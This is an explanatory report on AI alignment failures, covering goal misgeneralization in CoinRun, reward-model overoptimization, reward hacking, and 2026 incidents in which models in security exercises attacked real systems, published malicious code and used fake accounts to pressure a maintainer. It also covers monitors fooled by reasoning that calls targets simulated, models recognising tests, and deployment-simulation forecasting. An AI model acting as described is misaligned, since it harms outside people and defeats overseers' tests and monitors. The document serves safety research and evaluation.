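The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that had learned to get the coin would earn the same reward as one that had learned to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin in testing, agents ran past it to the end of the level.

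An agent that ignores the coin will hit it by accident in many levels, so the success rate has to be compared with a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In the 2021 study, the agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

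Training on more levels of the same kind does not help, because every one of them fits both goals. The agent in the 2023 experiment had already trained on 100,000 levels. Varying the levels helps, as in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

### Optimising a learned reward

Most tasks have no simple measure of success, so developers of language models often train a reward model to predict how people would score an answer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. The reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on its own data and still lead to very bad behaviour, because this training changes which answers the language model gives.

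Suppose 99.9% of the answers in the data are honest, and both people and the reward model score them 0.9 out of 1. The other 0.1% contain invented references. People who checked would give these answers 0, but the reward model gives them 1. The reward model's average error on the data is only 0.001. But a language model that maximises the reward model's score will invent references every time, and its score from people who check will fall from 0.9 to 0.

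The same construction works for any bad policy whose trajectories are rare in the data. Suppose that true and learned scores both lie between 0 and 1, and that the trajectories the bad policy can produce have a total probability of at most ε in the data. A learned score that gives all these trajectories 1, and is correct everywhere else, has an average error of at most ε, and no policy gets a higher learned score than the bad one. A small average error is therefore not enough for a guarantee, although this does not show that training a reward model will usually produce an error of this kind.

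A guarantee requires coverage. If every possible trajectory has a probability of at least p in the data, an average error of ε means that no single trajectory's score is off by more than ε/p. The policy with the highest learned score can then fall short of the best policy by at most

2ε/p,

because the reward model may overrate the first by ε/p and underrate the second by ε/p. With ten choices between two actions, and all 1,024 sequences equally common in the data, keeping the shortfall below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.00005. With 20 choices, the error has to be about a thousand times smaller still.

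Developers often limit the change in behaviour by subtracting from the score a penalty of β times the KL divergence of the new model from the original. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, answers with invented references get a learned score 0.1 higher than the others. Their share of the answers rises from 0.1% to 0.3% for β = 0.1, to 13% for β = 0.02 and to 96% for β = 0.01. The density-ratio bound for new populations still applies, but here training itself raises the ratio, to about 960 for β = 0.01.

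Agents can still exploit their reward when automatic tests replace the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected outputs directly into their programs or tamper with the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to.

### Real systems in simulated exercises

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real systems while working on security exercises. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information, the flag, on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic reports that the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions did not specify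 which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products were off.

The incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | Simulated |
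| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, and stopped after recognising a real company | Part of a replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied a real company's user data and changed records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

The Opus 4.6 version had accidentally made its own exercise impossible. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to quit did not work. Anthropic found no sign that the models in any of the incidents coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions.

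Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 runs. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before.

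The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident on 28 July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, several models had attempted one exercise a total of 122 times, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Here the internet access was deliberate, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes. According to that assessment, nine of the 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts, which leaves one among the other models' 79. In the most severe case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused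 no real-world harm.

None of these rates can be applied to another setting. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review (about 4 in 100,000) involved break-ins, while 8% of the runs in AISI's exercise involved unsanctioned actions. The two counts use different definitions, but a difference this large probably comes mainly from the situations the models faced.

### Replaying the decisions

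To learn what had influenced the models, Anthropic edited the transcripts and restarted the models from chosen points in them. It also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. These copies classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

The table shows how often the models continued with and without particular additions to the transcript.

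| Model | Addition | Continued without it | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, as the latest message | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |
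| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the user forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already described its target as real, so further proof of this did not change its behavior, but signs that it lacked permission did. Most of the actions it still took after the notice only read information. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. When told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 did not publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

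The reminder lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 after only three more turns. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started it. In the running-sum experiment, a model's earlier mistakes similarly made new ones more likely. A test in which the agent receives its instructions and acts once would miss this effect.

The internal research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each block of ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, half of such runs would stop within about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are strongly correlated, some runs might continue indefinitely. When Anthropic changed the instructions to give the model a command for abandoning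 an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay that started when its original target disappeared.

These replays start from histories that already contain misconduct, which may encourage more, and language models graded the results. Anthropic therefore trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own replications, in which Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the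 situation as simulated, because otherwise a model could excuse any failed test by calling it unreal.

### Gaps in the tests and in training

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated that misconduct this severe could occur. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and real and that could not be solved within the permitted systems.

Anthropic has since built simulated exercises of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated auditor tries to provoke misconduct in these exercises, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Another set of tasks tempts models to break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic reports a higher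 rate on the sandbox tasks, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6, although it describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all these tests.

A coincidence like the one in CoinRun may be part of the explanation. Many of the models' training tasks use imitation websites and applications. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated is right during these tasks, and its reckless actions harm nobody, but the same conclusion is wrong on the real internet. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these cases came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty and could not be solved. The cases became rarer during training, so the reward did not obviously encourage them, and Anthropic has found no definitive root cause.

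A training decision probably made the problem worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other had not, and its reward also penalised unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, by a margin within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. Researchers later trained a copy on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1.

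Reward hacking in training can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, then tested it in a simplified simulation of a cyberattack that had involved another company's model. The exercise could not be completed honestly, and under the instructions, exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The variant attacked a simulated outside service in 38% of runs (interval roughly 26% to 52%). None of eight production models attacked it. Anthropic's remedies are to repair or remove training tasks that reward cheating and to add tasks that reward stopping.

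A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can fail in the same way as a test. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the reasoning described the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor flagged actions by the internal research model only when the reasoning was included. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

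### When a model recognises a test

In every simulated security exercise in which a model caused severe harm, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. The model was right, and Anthropic cannot be sure what it would have done if it had taken the situation to be real.

The resulting error can make a model look better or worse in tests than in use. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it will break the rule in 0.01% of tests and 0.95% of real situations, which is 95 times as often. Repeated test runs would only tighten the sampling bounds around 0.01%. A model that is reckless only when it thinks it is being tested would look worse in tests than in use.

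*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In a large reinforcement-learning run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the measured rate of this awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. In work with OpenAI's o3 model, some of the training intended to improve alignment at least doubled this awareness. A better test score after such training could therefore mean that the model behaves better in general, or only that it recognises more tests.

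A related concern is what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model predicts what its grader will reward and acts on that prediction. The grader can be a reward model in training, a test, or a monitor in deployment. Such a model might stop behaving well if it predicts that there is no grader, or that the grader will reward something else.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer Claude models' better results come from improved training or from awareness of being evaluated. A lower rate of harmful actions in simulation is consistent with either explanation.

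### Forecasts from real conversations

Tests built from real use are harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI researchers tried on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
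2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misconduct, and use automated graders to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misconduct, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13.

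Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The correlation overstates the method's usefulness, because some kinds of misconduct are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the forecasts with the assumption that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

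| Forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer than | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 8 of 11 kinds | 3 of 9 kinds |
| Estimate from troublesome prompts | 4 of 4 kinds | 2 of 5 kinds |

The method was therefore most useful when something had changed, but a developer does not know in advance whether anything has. In a test planned beforehand, it was no more accurate on average than assuming nothing had changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

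The method resembles teacher forcing, with whole replies in place of tokens. The new model continues a history that an earlier model helped to write, and its own reply never becomes part of a longer conversation. To measure the effect of using an earlier model's histories, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. If this effect had been the only source of error, the forecasts would have been off by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the testing software and the real product. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

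When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated ones as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it mentions the possibility unprompted. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of runs of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

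Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and services could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the same time, records of past tool calls and read-only connections to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 judge, shown one real and one simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time. A stronger judge or agent might still find differences.

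Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the ChatGPT study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close decision about a release.

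OpenAI's own data also have gaps. The main study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and software that uses the models directly. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A single reply to an ordinary message is also weak evidence of how an agent behaves after a thousand actions on an impossible task.

Detecting rare failures takes far more data. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and using weights to correct the estimate. This could help with failures that old conversations can trigger, but it would not help if the failure depends on a tool that no earlier user had.
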